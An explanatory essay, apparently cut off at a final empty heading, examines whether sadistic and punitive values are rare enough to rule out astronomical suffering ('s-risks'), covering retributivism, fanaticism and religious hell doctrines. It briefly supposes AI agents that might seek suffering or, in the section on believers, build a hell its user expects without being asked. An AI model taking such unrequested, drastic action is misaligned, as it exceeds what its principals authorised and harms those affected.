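# The argument that sadistic and punitive values are too rare to cause astronomical suffering

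## Suffering as a goal, as a means and as a side effect

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. Meat producers kill about 70 billion land animals a year, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, and many of those animals live in miserable conditions. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, still does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has already come true, because an s-risk would have to exceed all present suffering by several orders of magnitude. People who take suffering on that scale seriously usually have in mind that civilization may spread through space and may come to run enormous numbers of digital minds, which are minds that exist as computer programs. Philosophers dispute whether such minds could suffer, but some theories of consciousness allow it.

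Astronomical suffering could happen because somebody powerful wants it. A common answer is that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, so the chance of such an outcome is too small to matter much. How strong this rarity argument looks depends a good deal on what "wanting suffering" means, and people who write about it use the key words in different senses.

### Agential, incidental and natural s-risks

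Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about, and most later writers, DiGiovanni among them, have kept his three classes.

In an agential s-risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose. For example, a dictator with a permanent hold on advanced technology might use it to torture the members of a group he hates. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. A civilization might make vast numbers of digital minds do its computing and never ask whether the work hurts them. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. If many planets held wild animals that endured the same hunger, disease and predation as animals on Earth, the total suffering could be astronomical. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying of the three, because there is no sign of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear.

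The classes are based on cause, so the same suffering can belong to different classes. The suffering of wild animals on a distant planet is a natural s-risk if life arose there by itself, but an incidental one if human settlers brought the animals to make the planet green. Baumann's incidental class includes suffering caused by agents who care nothing for their victims, and also by agents who would prefer a painless method but are unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires.

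He offers his scenarios as informed guesses, and warns that people easily mistake a vivid example for a typical one. S-risks nobody has thought of yet may outweigh all those on his list. His warning is especially relevant to agential s-risks, because they have the most vivid examples.

### Wanted for itself, or for what it brings about

People who inflict suffering on purpose may want it as a means or as a goal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* illustrates this by comparing punishment with taxation. Taxes burden people only incidentally, and it would be better if a government could raise the same money without anyone feeling the loss. Punishment has to burden the person punished to serve its purpose. If the purpose is to deter other offenders, the penalty has to hurt because a painless one would frighten nobody. But people who punish because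 they think the offender deserves to suffer would want the burden even if no potential offender ever heard of it.

Suffering can be a side effect, a means or an end. We can usually tell these apart by asking how the agent would react if the suffering were removed and everything else stayed the same. If the suffering is a side effect, the agent would not mind. If it is a means, the agent would agree as long as the result still came about. If it is an end, the agent would lose what it wanted. An agent that wants suffering as an end has an intrinsic preference for it.

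Agential s-risks include suffering caused as a goal and suffering caused as a means. DiGiovanni suggests that artificial agents might aim at suffering for its own sake or because it helps them reach another goal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, likewise list sadism and "strategic reasons" as separate motives for creating minds in agony. Carrying out a threat against an opponent would count as a strategic reason.

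Means and side effects are harder to tell apart from each other than from goals. Baumann discusses the possibility that future researchers will run huge numbers of simulated minds to learn from them. He classes this as an incidental s-risk and describes the suffering in such experiments as instrumental. The suffering could be a means or a side effect, depending on what the researchers study. If they want to know how a society of minds would behave, and the pain merely comes along with realistic minds, it is a side effect. If they are studying pain itself, they need it, so it is a means.

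The rarity argument applies directly only to suffering as a goal. Its premise is that few agents want suffering for its own sake, and a ruler who tortures suspects to get confessions may not want it in that way. To show that suffering as a means is also unlikely, a skeptic would need a further premise about how often cruelty is useful and how often agents would be willing to use it. That premise could be true, but it doesn't follow from the rarity of sadists.

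A reader made a version of this point in a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that the Mongol conquerors did not think their enemies were evil, but killed on a vast scale because they wanted an empire. A co-author of the essay replied by asking why a pure conqueror would be intrinsically motivated to inflict extreme and eternal suffering on anyone. The two were discussing different harms. Conquest can explain a great deal of killing, but it gives the conqueror no obvious reason to keep hurting people who have already submitted.

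### A ruler and her prisoner

Suppose a ruler keeps a man in a cell, where the cold and an old injury give him constant pain. He wants to go home. A physician offers her a drug that would end the man's pain and change nothing else. Her answer depends on her motive, even when the cell, the man and his pain are the same.

In the first version, she wants him to be in pain and does not care whether he has done anything wrong. She refuses the drug because it would remove her reason for keeping him. This is sadism, which means wanting or enjoying the suffering of others whether or not they are thought to deserve it.

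Now suppose she believes that the man ordered a massacre. She takes no pleasure in his pain and may find it hard to look at, but she thinks it right that he should feel it, so she refuses the drug too. If another man confessed to the massacre, though, she would send for the physician at once. Her values are punitive, meaning that she has an intrinsic preference that beings she judges guilty or evil should suffer. The essay *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* draws a similar distinction between sadists, who may enjoy inflicting suffering, and fanatics, who may believe it morally good to inflict it on "wrongdoers", a category that can include everyone outside the faith.

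Spite is an intrinsic wish to frustrate what another agent wants, whether or not this makes the agent suffer. For example, a spiteful ruler keeps a man locked up because he wants to leave. She can let a doctor relieve his pain, since he will still want to leave, but if he came to like the cell, she would force him out. In practice, spite tends to mix with sadism. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) gives the example of someone who talks loudly about how much he loves meat in order to enjoy a vegetarian's distress. He frustrates the vegetarian's wishes as a means of causing that distress.

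In the case of indifference, the ruler wants the prisoner out of the way because he knows a state secret, and she doesn't care whether he suffers. She accepts the painkilling drug if it is free and refuses it if it costs a coin.

Finally, she may keep him in pain so that his cries frighten her other subjects into obedience. She would accept the drug if she could rely on him to keep crying out convincingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) uses the same idea in a thought experiment. A judge secretly sends a convicted rapist to a pleasant tropical island and releases staged footage of him in prison clothes. Illness has left the man unable to attack anyone, and the footage frightens potential offenders as much as a real punishment would. Many people still feel that the judge has acted unjustly, and deterrence cannot explain why.

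That feeling is the starting point of retributivism, which here means the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their deserved suffering is good in itself. Philosophers of punishment use the word more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retributivists hold that people who culpably commit serious wrongs deserve proportionate punishment, that it is right or good in itself for a legitimate authority to impose it, and that nobody may impose more than the wrong warrants. Michael Moore, the best-known defender of the view, treats giving the guilty what they deserve as an intrinsic good. Other retributivists accept a duty to punish but deny that suffering is ever good in itself. Some say that what the wrongdoer deserves is to feel guilt or to lose his liberty.

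Two of these details bear on s-risks. The rule of proportion limits how much suffering a retributivist may want, so a ruler who held the philosophers' view would have to end even a mass murderer's pain at some point. Punitive values in general have no built-in limit. Retribution also need not involve pleasure in pain. Robert Nozick distinguished it from revenge partly on the grounds that an avenger enjoys the other person's suffering, while a retributivist feels either nothing in particular or satisfaction that justice has been done. Baumann uses "retributivism" to mean seeking vengeance for real or perceived wrongs, which is closer to what Nozick called revenge.

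### How a definition changes the count

Psychologists mostly define sadism in terms of pleasure. *Sadism* (Foulkes, 2019), a review of the research, defines it as a tendency to enjoy other people's physical or psychological suffering. Some researchers she discusses would also count people who are cruel in order to dominate. Foulkes uses the narrower definition, partly because every definition in the field includes pleasure but only some include power, and partly because a person who hurts others to gain power over them may well enjoy that power.

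Buhler bases his definition of sadism on what worries him about the future rather than on a personality trait. He defines it as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering (given a certain context)". This doesn't require pleasure, so it includes a person who wants an enemy to suffer because the enemy deserves it, and who merely finds the suffering fair. Buhler used the same definition in a second essay, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (September 2025), about how s-risks depend on what powerful agents are able and willing to do.

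Buhler's definition also excludes some people who seem sadistic. He points out that spectators at a bullfight may just enjoy an impressive show and lack empathy for the bull. For the same reason, he doubts that a questionnaire item on finding fist-fights exciting measures sadism.

Foulkes's definition covers only one of the five rulers, the one who enjoys the pain. Buhler's also covers the ruler who thinks the pain is deserved. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton use a different criterion in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. They list vengefulness as one form of spite, along with a general wish to thwart everyone and a wish to harm particular groups. The punitive ruler is spiteful by their account, though she might care only about the man's pain and not about his plans.

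Sadistic and punitive values can look rare or common on the same evidence, depending on whether we count only an unconditional wish for others to suffer or also a conditional one. Macé and colleagues call a general preference for imposing large costs on others, whatever the circumstances, rare in humans, but they call a preference for punishing some kinds of perceived wrongdoing ubiquitous. DiGiovanni similarly claims that few people want suffering to increase indiscriminately, but many feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require. Buhler also thinks that almost all humans have some weak form of sadism.

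The same thing happens with single survey questions. One short questionnaire includes the statement "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people". Buhler lists agreement with it among the fairly solid signs of sadism, but Foulkes thinks it has more to do with provoked aggression and poor emotional control than with sadism.

Both ways of counting are legitimate, but each can mislead. The wide count includes torturers but also customers who write vicious reviews of a shop that treated them badly, one of Buhler's examples, so a high count need not mean a large danger. The narrow count leaves out an inquisitor who takes no pleasure in his work but would willingly continue it forever. An argument goes wrong when it uses one count in its premise and the other in its conclusion, for instance by citing the rarity of people who enjoy cruelty to show that hardly anyone would want the damned to burn.

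### Who argues about this, and why

Few people debate this argument. Most of them write within or close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many think the far future matters greatly because so many beings may live in it. Whether that future is likely to be good depends partly on what its most powerful inhabitants will want.

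Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents might create minds designed for extreme happiness or extreme misery, and that such minds could matter more to the total value of the future than all the side effects of everything else those agents do. If far more agents want to create happy minds than miserable ones, that is a reason to favour humanity surviving and spreading. If cruel or punitive wishes are common among those who hold power, the total looks worse, and the case for making survival the first priority is weaker.

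It also affects practical choices. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but so few people work on them that an extra hour of effort might still achieve more there. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs astronomical suffering against extinction partly because a measure that lowers one risk may raise the other. For people who have already decided to reduce s-risks, the choice of work depends on which motive they fear. Making painless methods cheaper would not dissuade a ruler who wants to inflict pain. Keeping sadists and fanatics out of power does little if a civilization depends on suffering that its members have never noticed.

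## The case that almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake

Most skeptics of agential s-risks were addressing a broader question, whether humanity's long-term future will contain more good than bad, and they gave the rarity of cruel wishes as one reason for hope. Even if that rarity is a reason to expect a good future overall, it may not be a reason to ignore the chance of deliberate torture.

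### Suffering as the easy way

West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, describes humans as "not evil, just lazy". He used to expect a bad future because technology had made animal farming both larger and crueller. An acquaintance changed his mind by pointing out that people did not want farm animals to suffer. They wanted tasty food, and the easiest way to produce it happened to cause suffering.

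If almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake, it will last only where it saves somebody effort, and West expects such cases to become fewer. Farmers once needed horses and mules, which can feel pain, but now they use trucks. Slave owners exploited conscious people because nothing else could harvest cocoa, but a robot with no experiences could do the same job. Meat grown without a conscious animal may one day cost less than meat from a live one. West adds that most people will make a small effort to spare others pain, and that technology keeps reducing that effort.

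West infers people's motives from what they buy. Some people are vegan, and more pay extra for animal products they believe are less inhumane. Some shoppers look for chocolate made without slave labour. West knows of no large group that goes out of its way to cause farm animals more pain, or that seeks out chocolate made by slaves. If cruelty were as common a motive as kindness, we would expect to see such groups too.

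Shoppers who pay more for higher-welfare chicken products provide better evidence than a survey, since they give up money. The evidence is imperfect because the ordinary product is usually both crueller and cheaper, so a shopper who liked cruelty would already be getting it at a lower price. Still, sellers cater to some very unusual tastes, and none seems to market products as causing extra pain, so people who want chickens to suffer must be rare.

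But people don't blame chickens for anything, so their shopping habits are evidence about sadism much more than about punitive values. To learn about punitive values, we would have to look at how people treat murderers, traitors and heretics. A reader commented on West's post that history is full of unnecessary sadism, such as torture for religious reasons, and that modern Western values are an anomaly. West answered that a desire for power seemed to explain the examples he could think of better than a desire for suffering as an end. That may be true of many persecutions, but an inquisitor who wants obedience may also believe that heretics deserve to burn.

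Other readers objected to the claim about technology. One imagined people playing a historical or fantasy character in a simulated world, where the easiest way to get realistic company might be to fill the world with conscious characters. The same reader thought that the easiest ways to motivate, punish or experiment on digital minds might also hurt them. West agreed that his argument becomes weaker the more uses suffering has. These objections don't dispute his view of human motives, which is the only part of his post that the rarity argument depends on. He did not present the post as a decisive answer to worries about s-risks, and he told another reader that he wasn't ruling out a bad outcome, only saying that it would take effort to bring about.

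### Opposed values in a large space of possible values

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue more abstractly, comparing what future agents will want for others with what we would want after long and well-informed reflection. The two sets of preferences are parallel if they agree exactly, orthogonal if each side is indifferent to what the other values, and anti-parallel if future agents value exactly what we consider bad.

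The standard example of an orthogonal agent is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. It might destroy us for our atoms, but it has no aversion to flourishing life, just as we have no aversion to paperclips. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also imagine that we come to care about the freedom of some class of beings. Future agents may well not care about these beings, but it would be strange if they specifically wanted them to be unfree. More generally, they argue that there are so many possible preferences that values which differ from ours are much more likely to be completely different than exactly opposite.

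We can picture each agent's values as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every thing an agent might care about. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If we pick an arrow at random in a space of *n* dimensions, its cosine with ours is 0 on average and typically differs from 0 by about 1/√*n*. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, and the chance of a cosine below −0.5 is less than one in a million, so an agent with random values would almost never have values strongly opposed to ours.

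By symmetry, the chance of a cosine above 0.5 is equally small. Agents with values similar to ours are therefore as rare in this space as agents with opposed values, and the size of the space is no reason to expect more of the former. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect more of them because they think future agents may care about moral reflection and have better conditions for it than we do, and that human values may carry over into the future to some extent.

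Evolution, upbringing and culture shape what people want, so real values are not a random draw from all possible ones. Much of what people want also concerns other people, some of whom they love, envy or resent. An agent that never thinks about minds has no wish for them to suffer. But once an agent cares how others feel, most of the space of possible goals is irrelevant, and the remaining question is whether it wants them to feel better or worse. A commenter on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the goals of maximising flourishing and maximising suffering very close to each other in the space of possible designs. The commenter sees no realistic way for an AI to end up wanting suffering, but expects human sadists to torture digital minds for fun.

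An agential s-risk also doesn't require an agent whose values are exactly opposed to ours. A ruler could agree with us about 99 things out of 100, all equally important to her, and want the opposite of what we want on the last one, the fate of a people she hates. The cosine between her values and ours would be 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but she would still torture that people if she could. Agents who oppose us about the treatment of some person or group are found throughout the space of possible values, not only in the small region where agents oppose us on everything.

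The argument from the size of the space is therefore of limited use for humans and anything that inherits their values, so the case rests mostly on Brauner and Grosse-Holz's observations about people. They acknowledge that sadistic, hateful and vengeful wishes exist, but argue that most people, past and present, have intended to be loving and friendly more than to do harm. Most people would like all humans and animals to be happy if it required no sacrifice, and fewer have a general wish for suffering. Societies have rules against hurting (some) others and no comparable rules against helping them. Violence has declined over the centuries, and people cause most of today's suffering out of indifference.

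They concede that the balance is hard to quantify, and suggest comparing how much money goes to kind and cruel wishes. Some public spending plainly serves kind wishes. They find it less clear that any budget serves cruel ones, although they would count at least part of military spending. They leave out prisons, which a retributivist would fund partly so that offenders suffer. Their remark about a general wish for suffering similarly leaves out punitive people, who have no such wish and may sincerely want happiness for everyone who has not forfeited it. These observations are persuasive evidence that few people are sadists, but much weaker evidence about how many people would want a particular group to suffer.

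### Doing bad things because they are bad

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, gave the best-known version of the argument. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that some agents systematically pursue good things because they are good, but very few pursue bad things because they are bad. In his view, people who do harm are mostly acting out of self-interest or are confused about what is good.

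It did not strike him as crazy that humanity might get through its present dangers, think for a long time about what would be best, and set out to build it. He found it very hard to believe that everybody would get together and decide to make the worst world possible. He concluded that we may well squander most of the future's potential, but that we are much less likely to bring about anything close to the worst. At the start of the discussion he had called the evidence on the whole subject pretty weak, though he later described this argument as very powerful.

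MacAskill gives a fuller version of the argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Persson and Savulescu (2024) quote it at length in *On the prospects of longtermism* before criticising it. MacAskill writes that even the worst atrocities have typically been a means to something else or a side effect. He suggests that people may have committed even sadistic acts partly to keep power or signal status. He calls the best possible future "eutopia" and the worst "anti-eutopia", and thinks eutopia is much more likely. He grants that anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good, because the worst experiences are more extreme than the best ones.

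Persson and Savulescu accept that people rarely or never produce bad things simply because those things are bad. They reason that pleasure by itself cannot attract one person and repel another, so if somebody responds badly to a pleasure, something else about the situation must explain the response. If we apply the same reasoning to pain, a person who welcomes another's pain must be responding to the pain together with something else, such as the other person's guilt.

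The asymmetry therefore rules out little. The ruler who refuses her prisoner a painkiller because he ordered a massacre thinks his suffering is good, so she is not pursuing something bad because it is bad. MacAskill could call her confused, but his claim gives no reason to think that few people are confused in this way. "Hardly anyone wants what is bad because it is bad" could be true even if most people wanted the wicked to suffer forever. The rarity argument needs the stronger claim that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, whatever they think of its moral worth. A reader who responded to the interview in *Is the future good in expectation?* described the asymmetry as one between altruism and sadism, and found it unpersuasive. That wording is closer to what the rarity argument needs, but it also leaves out people with punitive values.

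Persson and Savulescu's own objection is to the step from motives to outcomes. They argue that harming is easier than helping because a living body or a society works only while many parts work together, and damage to one part can bring down the whole. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. A hellish future could therefore come about through mistakes, side effects or badly chosen means, without anyone wanting it. They add that we can learn little about the futures in between by comparing the two extremes. Eutopia could be more likely than anti-eutopia even if the most likely future were a fairly bad one.

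These are good objections to MacAskill's optimism, but they don't count against the claim that cruel motives are rare, which Persson and Savulescu accept almost entirely.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the rarity argument step by step. Put together from what they do write, it goes like this:

1. Few agents have an intrinsic preference for suffering.
2. Agents who have such a preference do not, on average, hold more power than other agents.
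3. Those who do hold power would not use it to cause suffering on a vast scale, or others would stop them.
4. So the suffering we should expect from such preferences is negligible.

The share of all power that goes into causing suffering for its own sake is *f* × *k* × *q*, where *f* is the fraction of agents who want such suffering, *k* is their average power divided by the average power of all agents, and *q* is the fraction of their power that they manage to use to cause it. Nobody has measured these quantities. For illustration, if one agent in a hundred has this preference, these agents have average power, and they use a tenth of it to cause suffering, the share is one part in a thousand. A skeptic can therefore reach a small total without assuming that any one factor is tiny. But errors in the estimates also multiply. If such agents were ten times as powerful as average and used half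 their power to cause suffering, the share would be one part in twenty.

Almost all of West and MacAskill's argument supports premise 1. People who point to retributive justice and ideological hatred deny that premise, but they can still agree that sadists are rare.

Skeptics can support premise 2 with a reply, reported by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, to the worry that competition will weed out altruism. The reply is that long-term competition will favour patience more than selfishness. An altruist who cares about the distant future has good reason to save, gather resources and work with others against selfish rivals, so altruists need not lose. However, this advantage comes from patience, whatever the patient agent wants. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes this point about selfish and ideological values. A fanatic who plans for the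 next thousand years would gain as much as an altruist who does. This is enough for premise 2, which requires only that cruel agents have no special advantage. The argument fails if ruthlessness itself helps people to rise, as those who worry about malevolent leaders believe.

One skeptic in *Alignment to evil*, a LessWrong discussion, expects that anyone with more empathy than sadism would tend to grow more generous with unlimited power, because a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to be harsh. But having more empathy than sadism is weaker protection than it seems. A person may feel a great deal of empathy in general and none for the people he holds responsible for an atrocity.

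Law is the main support for premise 3. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a society in which 5% of people would like to inflict suffering on some powerless group and the other 95% would prefer that they didn't. In many kinds of society, the majority will pass laws against it, and fewer than 5% will actually do it. This depends on most people objecting. If 5% wanted to hurt the group, 5% objected and the remaining 90% did not care, we could not count on such a law. It also depends on the cruel minority having to obey the law, which a dictator who commands the police may not have to do.

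Bargaining could also be a check on suffering. Forethought suggests that if most people care little about digital minds, and treating them well costs little, a minority who do care could pay the rest to treat them better. This should work well with indifferent people but less well with cruel ones, for a reason that Brauner and Grosse-Holz touch on when they discuss compromise. People who want to preserve ecosystems may clash in practice with people who want to reduce wild animal suffering, but neither group wants what the other hates, so they have plenty of room for a deal. There is much less room when one side wants the very suffering that the other wants to prevent.

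Some people deny premise 3, arguing that advanced technology could let a very small group do enormous harm. AI complicates all three premises because it may add new kinds of agents, change who holds power, and remove the people who would have refused orders.

The argument leaves out suffering used as a means, which Forethought says a threat could bring about without any cruel values. In its example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. She threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. She doesn't want animals to suffer, and the threat works only because Bob cares about them. If he refuses and she carries it out, she makes the animals suffer deliberately.

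Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect blackmail of this kind to use few resources, because uncooperative behaviour is bad for everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less confident. They write that, on views that count suffering more heavily than happiness, carried-out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if they used only a small share of its resources, and might leave it worse than extinction. They are not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. They also say they have not looked into the matter closely, and that public writing on it is scarce because publicity might itself encourage threats.

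Someone who makes the reply from indifference can accept all four steps of the argument and still expect astronomical suffering as a side effect of things people want for ordinary reasons.

### Good on balance, and still terrible for some

West, Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and MacAskill argue that the future is likely to be good on balance. Such a future could still contain a great deal of deliberate cruelty, as their own figures show.

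In a rough calculation based on what they call wild guesses, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic wishes as on anti-altruistic ones. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that bad things such as suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as comparable goods. At the heavier weight, every 40 units of good come with one unit of bad that counts as 10, for a net value of 30. But if a civilization spent the resources of a billion Earths on these two kinds of wishes, about 24 million Earths' worth would go to the anti-altruistic ones. If even a small part of that went into making beings suffer, the result would easily be an s-risk in Baumann's sense, even though the future would be good overall on both sources' figures.

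The ratio of 40 to 1 is an average over possible futures. It could mean that a little cruelty is almost certain, or that there is a small chance of a future in which cruelty dominates. Either would matter to somebody who wants to prevent the worst suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz include deliberate cruelty in their calculation and weigh it against a possible benefit. They put a 20% chance on our discovering that the universe already contains beings that matter morally, and assume that altruists would then devote a quarter of their resources to relieving whatever is wrong. That comes to about 5% of the resources in question, against 2.5% that may go towards deliberately creating new harm. On these guesses, even a person who cares only about reducing suffering might favour human survival and expansion. They call the 5% an upper bound, since there may not be enough suffering out there to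 use up so much help.

The rarity of cruelty also doesn't show that a bad future is unlikely, because a future can be bad without anyone in it being cruel. A commenter on West's post guessed that there is perhaps an 80% chance that the far future will follow values alien to ours, and that such a future is as likely to be bad as good. Together, these guesses imply at least a 40% chance of a bad future.

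In *Better Futures*, MacAskill writes that we should take s-risks seriously and that they might be the top priority for people with certain values. But he suspects that making good futures better is generally more valuable, partly because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and partly because s-risks are hard to reduce. He says he is far from certain.

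Some people who worry about s-risks agree with the skeptics that they are unlikely. A contributor to *How likely are s-risks*, another LessWrong discussion, reports a common attitude that s-risks are very unlikely compared with either extinction or success in aligning AI, and thinks that people somewhat neglect them for that reason. Buhler, who has studied sadism as a source of s-risks, considers sadistic outcomes very unlikely by default. He warns that if hardly any agent would act on sadistic wishes unprompted, research and campaigning on the subject could make things worse by drawing attention to ideas that few people would otherwise have had.

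## The reply that people want the guilty and the hated to suffer

Critics of the rarity argument reply that it counts sadists but overlooks people who want a murderer, a traitor or a heretic to suffer because they think he deserves it. In their view, this wish is common, even among otherwise gentle people, and a movement that teaches its members to see their neighbours as evil can extend it to millions of victims.

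Philosophers of punishment provide some of the best support for the claim that punitive wishes are common. But they also describe a limit on deserved punishment that seems to rule out suffering on the scale of an s-risk.

### What the guilty deserve

Michael Moore holds that a wrongdoer's guilt is by itself a sufficient reason to punish him, and that society has a duty to set up institutions for doing so. Deterring others may help to offset the drawbacks of punishment, but in his view it does not justify punishing anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore defends retributivism by arguing that it best accounts for judgments people already make, rather than by deriving it from a deeper principle. His argument requires that most people want wrongdoers punished even if no other good comes of it, and that we have no reason to distrust this intuition.

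Moore's critics distrust the retributive intuition. Some suspect that it comes from a desire for vengeance, or from what Nietzsche called *ressentiment*, a mix of feelings in which Moore himself includes cruelty and sadism. T. M. Scanlon finds it morally repugnant to claim that anyone's suffering could be good in itself. Others deny that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve pain. But the encyclopedia treats it as clear that the vast majority of people share the intuition, so we can reject retributivism completely and still accept the psychological fact that Moore relies on. If wanting the guilty to suffer counts as an intrinsic preference for suffering, the first premise of the rarity argument looks false.

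A skeptic might answer that wanting a man punished differs from wanting him to suffer. The philosopher Mitchell Berman points out that Moore's view could mean either that punishment is good in itself, or that the wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself and punishment is only a means to it. Somebody who wants a rapist convicted and locked up may not mind if he is fairly content in his cell. The story of the judge and the tropical island doesn't show whether people want punishment or suffering, because the man on the island escapes both.

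The retributivists' rule that punishment must be proportionate to the wrong gives the skeptic a stronger answer. Philosophers mostly judge how grave a wrong is by the harm done or risked and by how much the wrongdoer was to blame. Even "an eye for an eye", which now sounds harsh, began as a limit that barred people from doing more harm in return than they had suffered. Moore adds that retributivists are not "monomaniacal", and he accepts that the costs of punishing have to be weighed against its value, so a ruler who followed him would have no reason to devote a galaxy to punishment.

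The rule of proportion limits total punishment as well as each individual punishment. If a wrongdoer may suffer at most *c* times as much as he culpably made others suffer, then all wrongdoers together may suffer at most *c* times as much as people have culpably inflicted. That is only part of all the suffering on Earth so far, which an s-risk exceeds by several orders of magnitude. Punishment could therefore amount to an s-risk only if *c* were in the thousands. An eye for an eye sets *c* at 1. This calculation leaves out the harm of death, for which a retributivist might want further pain, but it shows that a strict retributivist is far from wanting an s-risk.

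The limit is only as firm as people's sense of what is proportionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* reports evidence that people from many backgrounds rank assaults, thefts and frauds by seriousness with surprising consistency. But two people can agree on the whole ranking and still disagree about whether the worst offender deserves twenty years or eternity. A person can also accept that punishment should be proportionate but exaggerate how serious a wrong is. Theologians have defended an eternal hell on the grounds that a sin against an infinite God is infinitely grave, which would make endless punishment proportionate.

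Some philosophers doubt that the limit on punishment comes from retribution itself. *The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution* argues that criminal law is fair only because we restrict the principle of retribution, and that these restrictions are not themselves retributive. If this is also true of human psychology, and people first want to punish and then learn restraint from courts and customs, a person could lose that restraint and still want to punish.

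### How fanaticism could remove the limits

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanaticism could remove the limits that retributive wishes usually have on who should suffer and how much. Most people, they think, want to punish a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't endorse extreme or permanent suffering even for them.

Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism as the combination of absolute certainty, hatred of an out-group seen as evil, and readiness to use any means. Older definitions were broader. According to Katsafanas, in *Fanaticism and sacred values*, Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant all took a fanatic to be someone with an unwavering commitment to an ideal, who refuses to examine it and claims a non-rational authority for it. Katsafanas objects that a thoroughly peaceful and tolerant person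 could fit this description. Such a person would not pose the danger that worries Althaus and his co-authors, whose argument depends on fanatics hating an out-group.

Each part of their definition weakens a different restraint on punishment. Certainty removes doubt about who is guilty. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan that its leadership could not make mistakes, and on that assumption anyone it arrested must have done something. Hatred of an out-group increases the number of people considered guilty, sometimes to include everybody who disagrees. ISIS, for example, murdered other Muslims for being insufficiently pious. Hatred also makes the guilty seem irredeemable, so no amount of suffering or remorse is enough to end their punishment. Finally, people who accept any means will not be stopped by laws against torture.

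The effects of removing both limits multiply. Suppose that two rulers want people to suffer, though neither necessarily enjoys it. One wants one person in a thousand to suffer for ten years, and the other wants one in ten to suffer for ten thousand years. In a population of 8 billion, the first ruler wants 80 million person-years of suffering and the second wants 8 trillion, which is 100,000 times as much.

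The skeptic can answer that people may hate a group without wanting it to suffer. A fanatic may be satisfied if his enemies convert, leave or die. Althaus and his co-authors say only that some forms of fanaticism could remove the limits. They also note in a footnote that endorsing extreme eternal punishment may be inherently fanatical under their definition. If so, "fanatics want eternal punishment" is partly true by definition, and we learn little from it about how many people with fanatical politics or religion would want it.

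### Why a believer might try to build a hell

Althaus and his co-authors consider religion the more worrying source of such wishes, because the two largest faiths already describe endless, deserved suffering. They quote Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that the blessed in heaven will see the sufferings of the damned perfectly and rejoice in their punishment. They also quote a verse of the Quran in which God replaces the burnt skin of unbelievers so that they keep feeling the fire, and cite two hadiths (reported sayings of Muhammad) in which the damned outnumber the saved by a hundred or a thousand to one. Taken literally, these texts remove both limits on ordinary retribution.

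Many believers don't take religious texts about hell literally, or they give more weight to other texts. Some Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that he destroys the unredeemed instead of tormenting them, and Sufi Muslims emphasise mercy. In Hindu and Buddhist traditions, souls leave hell once they have exhausted their bad karma. Even the strictest orthodox Christians and Muslims hold that judgment belongs to God alone. Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed using technology to build a hell, and they expect most would call the idea blasphemous.

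So they look for ways a believer could come to build a hell himself, through confusion or wilful misreading. He might want to make scripture come true. People have tried to fulfil prophecies before. Some Christian Zionists support Israeli expansion in order to bring about the end times, and ISIS wasted resources on the unimportant town of Dabiq because a hadith named it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. He might also decide that carrying out God's will is a duty and that God has now supplied the tools. New sects could arise around new technology, and a sadist might adopt the doctrine as an excuse. An AI might also build the hell its user expects to exist, without being asked.

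A good reply to most of this is that a believer who is sure that God punishes the wicked perfectly has no need for a man-made hell. If he thinks one is necessary, he has begun to doubt the doctrine that made him want it. His faith may satisfy his wish for punishment before he acts on it. On this view, we should worry less about devout people than about people who still want the wicked to suffer but no longer believe that someone else will punish them.

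History only partly supports this reply. Believers who left final judgment to God still burned heretics and executed apostates, so reverence for divine justice did not stop them from punishing people themselves. But their punishments ended in death, and they believed that what happened afterward was not theirs to decide. Nobody has yet had the power to punish people beyond death, and it is hard to say how many would have refused it.

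### Traitors and class enemies

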